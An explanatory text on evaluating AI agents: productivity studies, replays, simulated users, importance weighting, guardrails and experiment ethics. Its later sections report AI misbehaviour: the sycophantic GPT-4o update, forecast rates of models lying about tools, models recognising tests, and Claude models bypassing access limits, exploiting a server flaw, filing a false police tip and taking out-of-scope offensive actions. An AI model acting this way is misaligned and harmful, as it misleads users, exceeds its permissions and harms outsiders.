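METR has also measured how AI affects developers' speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). At the time, the best models could complete 40 to 52 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. After the experiment, the developers believed that AI had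 made them about 20 percent faster, so their own estimates would have been misleading.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its estimates suggest that AI sped developers up, whereas the first experiment found a slowdown. Ten developers from the first experiment took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

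The true savings are probably larger than measured. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took. METR (2026) considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown, and is changing the experiment's design.

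One solution is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design stops developers from avoiding tasks, but a single task chosen by researchers is in effect a small benchmark that people complete with a model's help. The pilot also compares two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much time either one saves compared with working without AI.

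Time saved on a task may not make a whole company more productive. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output didn't rise by as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

### Ability and usefulness

Many public benchmarks measure how often an agent completes a clearly stated task alone. An agent that does better on this measure can still be less useful, because usefulness is how much better off someone is for having the agent, after counting the time they spend explaining, waiting, checking and correcting.

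Suppose a programming task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, or 10 minutes to check when an agent does it. Agent A succeeds 60 percent of the time, but its errors are hard to spot, so each failure wastes another 30 minutes before the developer gives up and does the task by hand. Agent B succeeds 50 percent of the time, but its errors are obvious and waste only 5 extra minutes. The developer spends an average of 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 46 minutes with agent A and 10 + 0.5 × 65 = 42.5 minutes with agent B, so agent B is more useful. If a reliable program did all the checking, the developer would spend an average of 24 minutes with agent A and 30 with agent B, and agent A's higher success rate would make it the better choice.

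A benchmark of full automation is most relevant where people leave an agent to work alone and a program can check the result. Real programming sessions are often different. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 agent sessions from JetBrains code editors. A third had at least three user messages, and in these longer sessions people moved between questions, planning, review and changes to the code. Three public collections of long sessions showed markedly different patterns. No single benchmark can match all of these users, so the researchers recommend that each benchmark name the use it is meant to represent.

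A fixed benchmark also has an advantage over user ratings when users' demands change. People may give a better agent harder work and judge it more severely, so ratings could stay the same even as agents improve. A benchmark uses the same tasks and standard for every model.

Users may also be unable or unwilling to judge what matters. Many of the shop's customers would give five stars to an agent that refunded every order, including those returned after the 30-day limit. A test that compares each refund with the policy would rightly fail that agent.

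## Replays, simulated users and logged data as substitutes for live users

The quiet shop needs three weeks of customers to detect even a 4-point improvement. If the team wants an answer tomorrow, it can run the new version on recorded conversations, have a language model play the customer, or reweight old logs to estimate what the new version would have achieved. These methods use more information about real customers than hand-written test cases do, but none shows how real customers respond to the new version as a whole.

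### Replaying recorded requests

In a replay, the team cuts off a recorded conversation after one of the customer's messages and has the new version of the agent write the next reply. The team can grade that reply but can't see how the customer would have reacted to it. If the new version asks a different question than the old version did, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits, and the replay has to stop. The team can also cut the conversation at a later message, but the new version then continues a conversation that the old version shaped.

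Shadow running sends each live request to both the old and new versions, but the customer sees only the old version's reply. The team can measure the new version's speed, cost and crash rate on current requests. If both versions could issue refunds, the shop might pay a customer twice, so the new version needs a copy of the database or a refund tool that records refunds without issuing them.

OpenAI has built two kinds of evaluation from ChatGPT traffic. One consists of prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on it don't represent average traffic. The other, which it calls deployment simulation, replays a random sample of traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it to forecast how often new models would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. An LLM judge graded the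 answers from the replays, and after each release the researchers ran the same judge on real traffic. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations.

Here are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
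| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21 and wrongly predicted that the rate would fall. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered. The researchers registered a set before the release, but they improved the method afterwards and based their main analysis on revised forecasts, which they fixed before looking at the real rates.

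Across three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both. In the preregistered comparison, replay was not significantly better than assuming that nothing would change.

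Replay was more useful when a behaviour's rate changed substantially. It beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. For disallowed content, replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes across the three releases, compared with 7 for the deliberately difficult prompts. A team doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it could treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate rather than as a reliable estimate.

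### Where replays go wrong

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, which separates errors in the replay system from changes in what users ask. The replay system caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated answers differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

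Tools are harder to reproduce, because a programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used last month have changed. To simulate its employees' programming sessions, OpenAI had another language model write the tools' responses. It gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared real and simulated runs. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 12 percent of the time. With all these resources, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

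Models can often recognise tests and may behave differently as a result. Replays are harder to recognise as tests than invented cases are. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5 percent of both real and replayed traffic as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of runs from conventional evaluations.

A team without logs could replay public conversations, but this works poorly for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) forecast misalignments in real use from WildChat, a public collection that Microsoft's researchers had found unrepresentative of Copilot's users. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

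OpenAI's replays generate only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve its forecasts, although three extra turns appeared to help Meta predict whether users would come back. OpenAI was forecasting problems such as hateful content, which a judge can find in a single reply, whereas a user's decision to return may depend on the whole conversation. A single reply also reveals little about how a model will behave on a task that takes hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

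### Simulated shoppers

Unlike a recorded customer, a simulated one can react to a new version of a product. The team gives a language model a description of a customer and a goal, lets it use one version of the product and records what it does. Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT A/B*, sent 1,000 simulated customers to shop on Amazon's website. Half saw the usual list of search filters and made 403 purchases, while the other half saw a shorter list and made 414. The researchers report that this difference is statistically significant and is in the same direction as the result of an experiment with two million people.

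The published counts don't support the claim of statistical significance. With 500 simulated customers in each arm, the purchase rates are 80.6 and 82.8 percent, a difference of 2.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.4 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time. Getting the direction right once is also weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time. The simulated customers were also more purposeful than real ones, making 1.4 searches per session instead of 6.4.

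Comparing simulations with many past experiments is more informative. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) did this for 50 shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify that had tested a new visual design. They sent 600 simulated shoppers to each shop, with personalities and goals derived from records of its real visitors. In 77 percent of the shops (interval 66 to 87 percent), the simulation correctly predicted whether the new design would make visitors more or less likely to put something in their carts. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.55.

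This accuracy depended on details of the simulation. When the researchers removed the descriptions of how each shop's visitors behave, the simulation got the direction right only 44 percent of the time. When they removed the memory of earlier pages, the figure was 42 percent. The researchers had chosen shops with plenty of traffic and substantial differences between the two designs, so accuracy for a small change would probably be lower.

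In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) tested simulation on 67 past experiments with marketing material. For each experiment, they modelled 1,000 simulated customers on real participants and asked each one whether they would click on the old version and on the new one. Unlike a real customer, a simulated one can see both versions for the first time, which made standard errors 2.4 times smaller. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70 percent of the time but greatly exaggerated its size. Its verdicts ("launch", "harmful" or "inconclusive") matched the real ones in 41 percent of experiments, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, a difference that could be due to chance.

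Hut and Masoero then corrected the simulations for 16 of the experiments. They simulated customers' behaviour in the period before each experiment and compared it with their real behaviour to measure how far the model overestimated their activity. The correction reduced the squared error by a factor of 77, which made the typical error about nine times smaller. However, the real effects were small, so always forecasting zero would also have produced a small error. The correction made the predicted sizes more realistic, but it didn't necessarily make the simulation better at distinguishing good changes from bad ones.

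Even 70 percent accuracy could help a team decide what to test first. Suppose 30 of a team's 100 ideas are improvements, and the simulation correctly classifies 70 percent of the improvements and 70 percent of the other ideas. It recommends 21 improvements and 21 other ideas, so the team runs 42 live experiments instead of 100, and half of the ideas it tests are improvements. However, it never tests the remaining 9 improvements.

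### Spotify's correction

Raw predictions can also underestimate effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a study in which GPT-4o mini predicted how often a typical reader would click on headlines that the website Upworthy had tested in past experiments. The predicted effect was only 39 percent as large as the human one, so a true gain of 1 percentage point would appear as about 0.4 points. Amazon's simulation erred in the opposite direction, so a team can't reuse another company's correction.

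Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, explain how to estimate one from experiments whose human results the team already knows. The team uses these to learn a calibration function,

*μ*(*x*, *y*) = the average human outcome for users with characteristics *x* and simulated outcome *y*

It then simulates both versions in the new experiment, converts each simulated outcome with *μ*, and compares the averages of the two arms. Suppose that in the shop's past experiments, a simulated resolution rate of 80 percent corresponded to a real rate of 70 percent, and a simulated rate of 84 percent to a real rate of 72 percent. If a new prompt raises the simulated rate from 80 to 84 percent, the team should expect a real gain of 2 percentage points.

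This works only under two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once the team knows a customer's characteristics and simulated outcome, knowing which version the customer used doesn't help predict the real outcome. A clarifying question that annoys real customers but not simulated ones would break this assumption. The simulated rate might rise to 84 percent while the real rate fell to 69. Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and real outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. It could fail if the shop started selling in another country or the provider updated the model that simulates the customers.

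The team can test a calibration function on past experiments that it left out when estimating the function. On the headlines, a straight-line calibration missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors, while two more flexible machine-learning methods came within the margin of error. But a function that works for past changes can still fail for a new one. Headlines are also a favourable case, since the changes are all short texts of the same kind and there are many past experiments. Spotify points out that the assumptions are least plausible for a change unlike anything the company has tried, which is when simulation would be most valuable.

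Random variation in the model's answers adds another error. In Persson and colleagues' linear case, it multiplies the estimated effect by

*V*/(*V* + *s*²/*K*)

where *V* is the variance of the model's average answer between cases with the same user characteristics, *s*² is the variance between repeated answers to one case, and *K* is the number of answers the team averages. If *V* and *s*² are equal, using one answer per case halves the effect. Averaging ten answers recovers 91 percent of it.

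### Simulated customers in conversation

The way a simulated customer talks can affect whether a support agent succeeds. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. They also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers.

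Most of the general-purpose models were easier to serve than people. They tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and accept mistakes without complaint. Short messages made up 29 percent of people's turns but 1 percent of GPT-4o's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but the average gap between its success rates and people's on tasks of similar difficulty grew from 18 to 29 points. That test had only 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still work.

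Results also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model, and the agent's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks moved from 67 to 76 percent. They also had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 39 percent of the time on tasks it had completed in 60 percent of simulated runs, and 31 percent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation. There were only three tasks at each level of simulated success, and the researchers had chosen the hardest ones because all five simulated runs failed, so any new runs were likely to show some improvement.

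An average can also hide differences between customers. The agent succeeded in 51 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation also predicted results less accurately for the second group.

Participants in both studies acted out written instructions, so customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from the simulations. People also used only one agent in each study, so the results don't show whether simulated and real customers would prefer the same version of an agent.

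The shop's clarifying question shows how a simulated comparison could go wrong. Suppose that with the old prompt, the agent guesses what the customer means and resolves 75 percent of vague requests. With the new prompt, it asks first and resolves 90 percent of the requests whose senders reply. Simulated customers always reply, so the new prompt appears to be 15 points better. If only 70 percent of real customers reply and the others leave, the agent resolves 63 percent of vague requests with the new prompt, which is 12 points worse than with the old one.

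### Reweighting logged decisions

Logs contain real customers' reactions, but only to what the old version did. Importance weighting uses them to estimate results for a new version by giving more weight to the decisions that it would make more often. Each decision gets the weight

probability that the new version makes it / probability that the old version made it

Suppose the old agent chose at random between offering a refund and a replacement for lost parcels, each half the time. Conversations were resolved 60 percent of the time when it offered a refund and 80 percent when it offered a replacement, for an average of 70 percent. A new version would offer a replacement 85 percent of the time. Replacements get a weight of 0.85/0.5, or 1.7, and refunds get 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.7 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 60, or 77 percent, which is an estimate of the new version's resolution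 rate made before any customer has used it.

The estimate is less precise than a direct measurement because some conversations count much more than others. Its variance grows roughly in proportion to the average squared weight, here 0.5 × 1.7² + 0.5 × 0.3², or about 1.5. A log of 2,000 such conversations is therefore about as informative as 1,300 conversations with the new version.

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the weights multiply. If the average squared weight is 1.5 at each step and the steps are independent, the average squared weight after 20 steps is 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300. A log of 500,000 conversations would then give an estimate only about as precise as one from 150 equally weighted conversations. Nearly all the logged conversations would have a weight close to zero, and a handful would determine the result.

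The problem is worse for language models because a reply is a long series of random choices, one for each token. An average squared weight of 1.05 per token would multiply the variance by about 17,000 over a 200-token reply. Weighting also can't help if the old version never wrote the kind of reply that the new one would, because the log contains no examples of it. The team could cap the largest weights, but this would bias the estimate by undercounting the conversations most typical of the new version. It could also predict outcomes with a model and use the weights only to correct the errors, much as prediction-powered inference does with ratings, but very large weights would still make the correction unreliable.

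Reweighting logged conversations works well for a single decision with a few options, such as whether to pass a customer to a human or which of three models should answer. The software has to choose at random, record the probability of each option, and give every option a reasonable chance. The rest of the agent must also stay the same. For example, if a shop's agent asks a clarifying question in a random 10 percent of conversations, the team can estimate the effect of always asking by giving those conversations a weight of 10 and the others a weight of zero. Only about 200 of 2,000 logged conversations would then count toward the estimate.

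Collecting such a log is a live experiment, but the team can reuse the data. For example, the team could estimate the effect of asking only new customers, or only those who mention a refund, without running another experiment. If it compares many such rules, it should test the best one on fresh data, as with prompts.

### Checking a substitute against past experiments

| Method | A question it can help answer | What it can't show |
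|---|---|---|
| Replay | How often will the next reply contain a known fault? | How customers will react |
| Shadow running | Is the new version fast and stable on today's traffic? | How customers will react |
| Simulated users | Which ideas should we test live first? | The size of the effect, without calibration |
| Importance weighting | Would another rule for one randomised decision work better? | The effect of behaviour missing from the log |

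Before relying on a method, a team should measure how well it agrees with the team's own live results. The team can apply the method to changes it has already tested with customers, without using those results to adjust the method, and compare the direction and size of the predicted effects with the real ones. It should also check that the method beats a simple forecast, such as no change. These checks take many experiments. If a simulation gets the direction right in 14 of 20, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. The quiet shop would need more than a year to run 20 experiments, and by then a new model might have replaced the one that simulates its customers.

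Live results also contain errors. If a change truly adds 1 point, an experiment with 2,000 users per arm will show a loss about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect simulator, judged against these results, would appear to get the direction right only about 75 percent of the time.

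## What live metrics miss and which experiments should not be run

Live metrics are limited to what a team can count, such as resolved conversations or thumbs-up ratings, and a change can raise the count while leaving customers worse off. A team that checks its test set against live experiments is still treating the live metric as the truth. Adding users makes the estimated effect on the metric more precise, but it doesn't show whether the change helped customers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well both in offline tests and with real users, then began to withdraw it three days later.

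### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model for release. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data.

One change affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model's answers are scored and it learns to write more like those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

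A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Its small A/B test tracked ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than the impressions of a few testers and released the new version.

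The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring an older version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail about the A/B test. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best offline scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the size of the test or of the effects. But if users really did like HH more, a larger test would only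 have made OpenAI more confident in releasing it.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific objection to consider.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, from late March. An A/B test measures the difference between two versions, so it also can't reveal a fault that both share.

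OpenAI then changed its release process. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when the A/B results look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. Volunteers have agreed to the risk, but they are probably keener on the product than most users, so their approval is weaker evidence of how other users would react.

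### Approval and benefit

Approval is still useful evidence. People often know whether an answer helped them, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also approve of answers for other reasons. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, which found that models of human preference often score a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a more accurate one.

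Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments on the effects of sycophantic answers. People who received them were more likely to think they were right and less likely to say that they should apologise or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to say that they would use the model again. People may not act on these stated intentions, but if they did return more often, a company that measured only return visits would count the sycophantic model as an improvement.

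Heavier use of a chatbot isn't reliable evidence that it benefits people more. OpenAI tracks return visits, and its spokesperson told the New York Times that they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

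An average approval score can't separate the people a model comforts from the people it harms. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, many users objected, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) estimates that about 100,000 people were still using GPT-4o every day. Some of them may have valued its warmth for good reasons. But The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. OpenAI officially attributed the retirement to declining traffic.

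A shop can face a milder version of the same problem. A customer writes that a new coat is too tight, and the agent replies that it will stretch. The customer keeps the coat, gives a thumbs-up and doesn't write again within seven days, so the conversation counts as resolved. Three months later the coat is still too tight, and the customer buys the next one from another shop.

### Guardrail metrics

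The shop could add a guardrail for this, such as the share of replies that contain a false reassurance. People or an LLM judge would grade a random sample of replies from each arm. OpenAI could have used a similar guardrail in its A/B test. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the test had no measure detailed enough to show it. But a guardrail protects users only from harms the team has thought of and can measure.

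The team also has to decide what counts as passing a guardrail. Many teams pass a change if the guardrail shows no significant harm, but small experiments are less likely to detect harm, so changes pass them more easily. Suppose the guardrail is the share of customers who receive accurate information, and it is 70 percent in both arms. With 2,000 users per arm, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.8 to 2.8 percentage points. The change would pass, even though the new version could be misleading an additional 2.8 percent of customers.

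A better rule is for the team to choose the largest drop it would accept, say 1 point, and pass the change only if the whole interval lies above −1. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. If the change truly makes no difference, about 33,000 users per arm give it an 80 percent chance of passing, the same number needed to detect a 1-point effect. The quiet shop can't meet this standard in three weeks, so it has to allow a larger drop, run the experiment for longer or rely on offline tests of accuracy.

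Adding guardrails makes the rule harder to satisfy. If a harmless change has an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. Raising that to about 80 percent requires a 98 percent chance of passing each guardrail, which takes roughly twice as many users. A team is better off with a few guardrails for the harms it most fears than with a long list.

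### Outcomes months later

OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The most direct way to measure a long-term effect is with a holdout group, which consists of randomly chosen users who keep the old version for months after everyone else moves to the new one.

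Suppose a shop with a million customers holds out 5 percent of them, and 40 percent of customers normally buy again within six months. Comparing the 50,000 held-out customers with the other 950,000, the shop could detect a change of about 0.6 percentage points in the repeat-purchase rate. A shop with 4,000 customers would hold out only 200 and could detect nothing smaller than 10 points.

The comparison is fair only if the held-out customers would otherwise have behaved like the rest, and if the new version doesn't affect them indirectly. The old version also has to stay the same for six months, which can be difficult when a team doesn't control its model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, although developers could still use it through the API. If the shop releases ten more changes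 in those six months, the team can't tell from the holdout which one drove customers away.

A team that can't wait six months can predict the long-term result from a short-term one, called a surrogate outcome. Suppose 50 percent of customers whose problem was resolved buy again within six months, compared with 30 percent of the others. If a new version raises the resolution rate by 3 points, the predicted gain in the repeat-purchase rate is 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 points.

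Like Spotify's correction for simulated users, this prediction depends on surrogacy and comparability. False reassurance violates surrogacy because it drives customers away without lowering the resolution rate. If the new version misled 5 percent of customers and made each of them 20 percentage points less likely to buy again, the repeat purchase rate would fall by 1 point. The predicted gain of 0.6 points would then become a loss of 0.4 points.

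The 20-point gap may also exaggerate the value of resolving a problem. Customers with simple problems are easier to help and may be more loyal anyway, so resolving a harder problem might not make a customer equally loyal. A team can check such predictions against holdout groups from a few past experiments before relying on them. This check matters even more for a surrogate such as daily return visits, because an agent can raise it directly by flattering users.

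### The number of people an experiment harms

Some harms are so rare that an experiment can detect them only by causing many of them. Suppose something terrible happens in 1 of every 100,000 conversations with the old version, and the new version doubles the rate. For rare events, the number of conversations needed in each arm is about

*n* = 2.8² × (*p*<sub>old</sub> + *p*<sub>new</sub>)/(*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>)²

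where *p*<sub>old</sub> and *p*<sub>new</sub> are the two rates. With rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, this comes to about 2.4 million conversations per arm. The quiet shop would need 66 years. The busy shop, with 500,000 users per arm, would expect 5 cases in one arm and 10 in the other, and would have at best about a one in four chance of detecting the difference.

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations and a new version doubles that rate, a team needs about 2.4 million conversations per arm to detect the change. It should expect about 24 cases with the old version and 48 with the new one. These case counts don't depend on how rare the harm is, but the size of the experiment does. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations requires 24,000 conversations per arm, and one that occurs once in a million requires 24 million. At any of these rates, the new version harms about 24 extra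 people before the team can expect to detect the doubling. If the logs capture only half of the cases, the experiment has to be twice as large, and about 48 extra people are harmed.

A company the size of OpenAI has enough users to run an experiment that could detect rare harms. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its researchers found that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT, so a randomised comparison could show how much harm the product does, but the figure alone doesn't. Detecting a rise from 0.07 to 0.08 percent would take about 1.2 million users per arm, and among 800 million users a rise that small would mean 80,000 more people showing these signs. In the spring of 2025, however, the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so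 it would have missed such a rise in an experiment of any size.

The team therefore has to look for severe harms before any user tries the new version. It can write test cases for dangerous situations, have experts play people in crisis, and add code that blocks the worst actions.

Counting near misses in a live experiment can also help. If the agent tries to refund a stranger once in 1,000 conversations and the refund tool blocks 99 percent of the attempts, a theft succeeds once in 100,000 conversations. By counting attempts, the team can detect a doubling in the attempt rate with 24,000 conversations per arm, and it should expect less than one successful theft in that sample. Attempts are then a surrogate for thefts, so the method works only if the tool blocks the new version's attempts at least as often as the old version's.

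A team should also act on a severe case without waiting for statistical significance. If the background rate is 1 in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10 percent chance of containing a case even if the new version is no worse. But the team can read the trajectory, and if the agent encouraged someone to stop taking a necessary medicine, the team knows what went wrong without comparing rates.

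### People outside the experiment

An agent that can send messages, fill in forms or run programs can affect people who have never used it. These people aren't in either arm of the experiment, so the effects on them aren't measured. For example, a shop's agent might raise its resolution rate by filing a claim with the courier for every late parcel, however weak the case. Customers would be pleased, but the courier's staff would have to read all the claims.

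An agent can affect people outside the test even in an offline evaluation with no users present. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

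Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

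The UK AI Security Institute had a more serious problem when it tested the hacking skills of another model, Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute's cyber tests no longer give models internet access by default. Telling an agent that its surroundings are real may not be enough to prevent such actions. When Anthropic edited the record of a similar incident to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

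Cutting an agent off from the internet makes a test less realistic, but that is clearly worth it for an agent that might attack a server. A company whose agent is less dangerous can give the agent copies of outside services during offline tests. In live experiments, the company can require a person to approve any message to an outsider and count those messages in each arm of the experiment.

### Experiments without consent

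Users rarely know they are in an A/B test. The best-known dispute about this concerns a Facebook experiment on about 689,000 users, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014. For a week, the company left some posts with positive or negative words out of people's feeds to see whether the mood of their own posts would change, and it did, very slightly. The users had agreed only to the site's general terms, and critics objected that the company had tried to alter people's emotions without asking them. The same objection applies to agents, perhaps with more force, because people tell chatbots things they would tell few others.

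Defenders of such tests reply that companies change their products anyway. A company that releases a new version to everyone without a test exposes more people to it and learns less, because it has no control group. OpenAI's A/B test of HH reached a small number of users, while the release that followed went out on a product with 500 million weekly users.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People frequently disapproved of an experiment comparing two policies, even though they thought it acceptable to impose either policy on everyone without testing it. In one example, a hospital wants doctors to remember a set of safety precautions, and can print them on their badges or hang them on the wall. Few people object to either plan, but more object to assigning patients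 at random to find out which works better.

Researchers disagree about whether people dislike experiments as such. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people considered a company's experiment about as acceptable as its worst arm. On that view, people objected to Facebook's test because it hid friends' posts to influence someone's mood, and they would also have objected if the company had done this to everyone. Either way, opinion surveys can't settle what a company owes its users. A patient may reasonably accept a hospital's policy because they trust the hospital to know what it is doing, and lose that trust on learning that it doesn't.

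The defence is strong when the company would be willing to give either version to everyone and doesn't know which is better, as in the shop's test of a clarifying question. It is much weaker when nobody intends to release one of the versions. Fin's delay experiment, which made some customers wait up to 20 extra seconds, was of this kind, but the harm to each customer was trivial. Testing a deliberately more flattering chatbot on people in distress to measure the effect on return visits would be unacceptable without their informed consent, and probably even with it.

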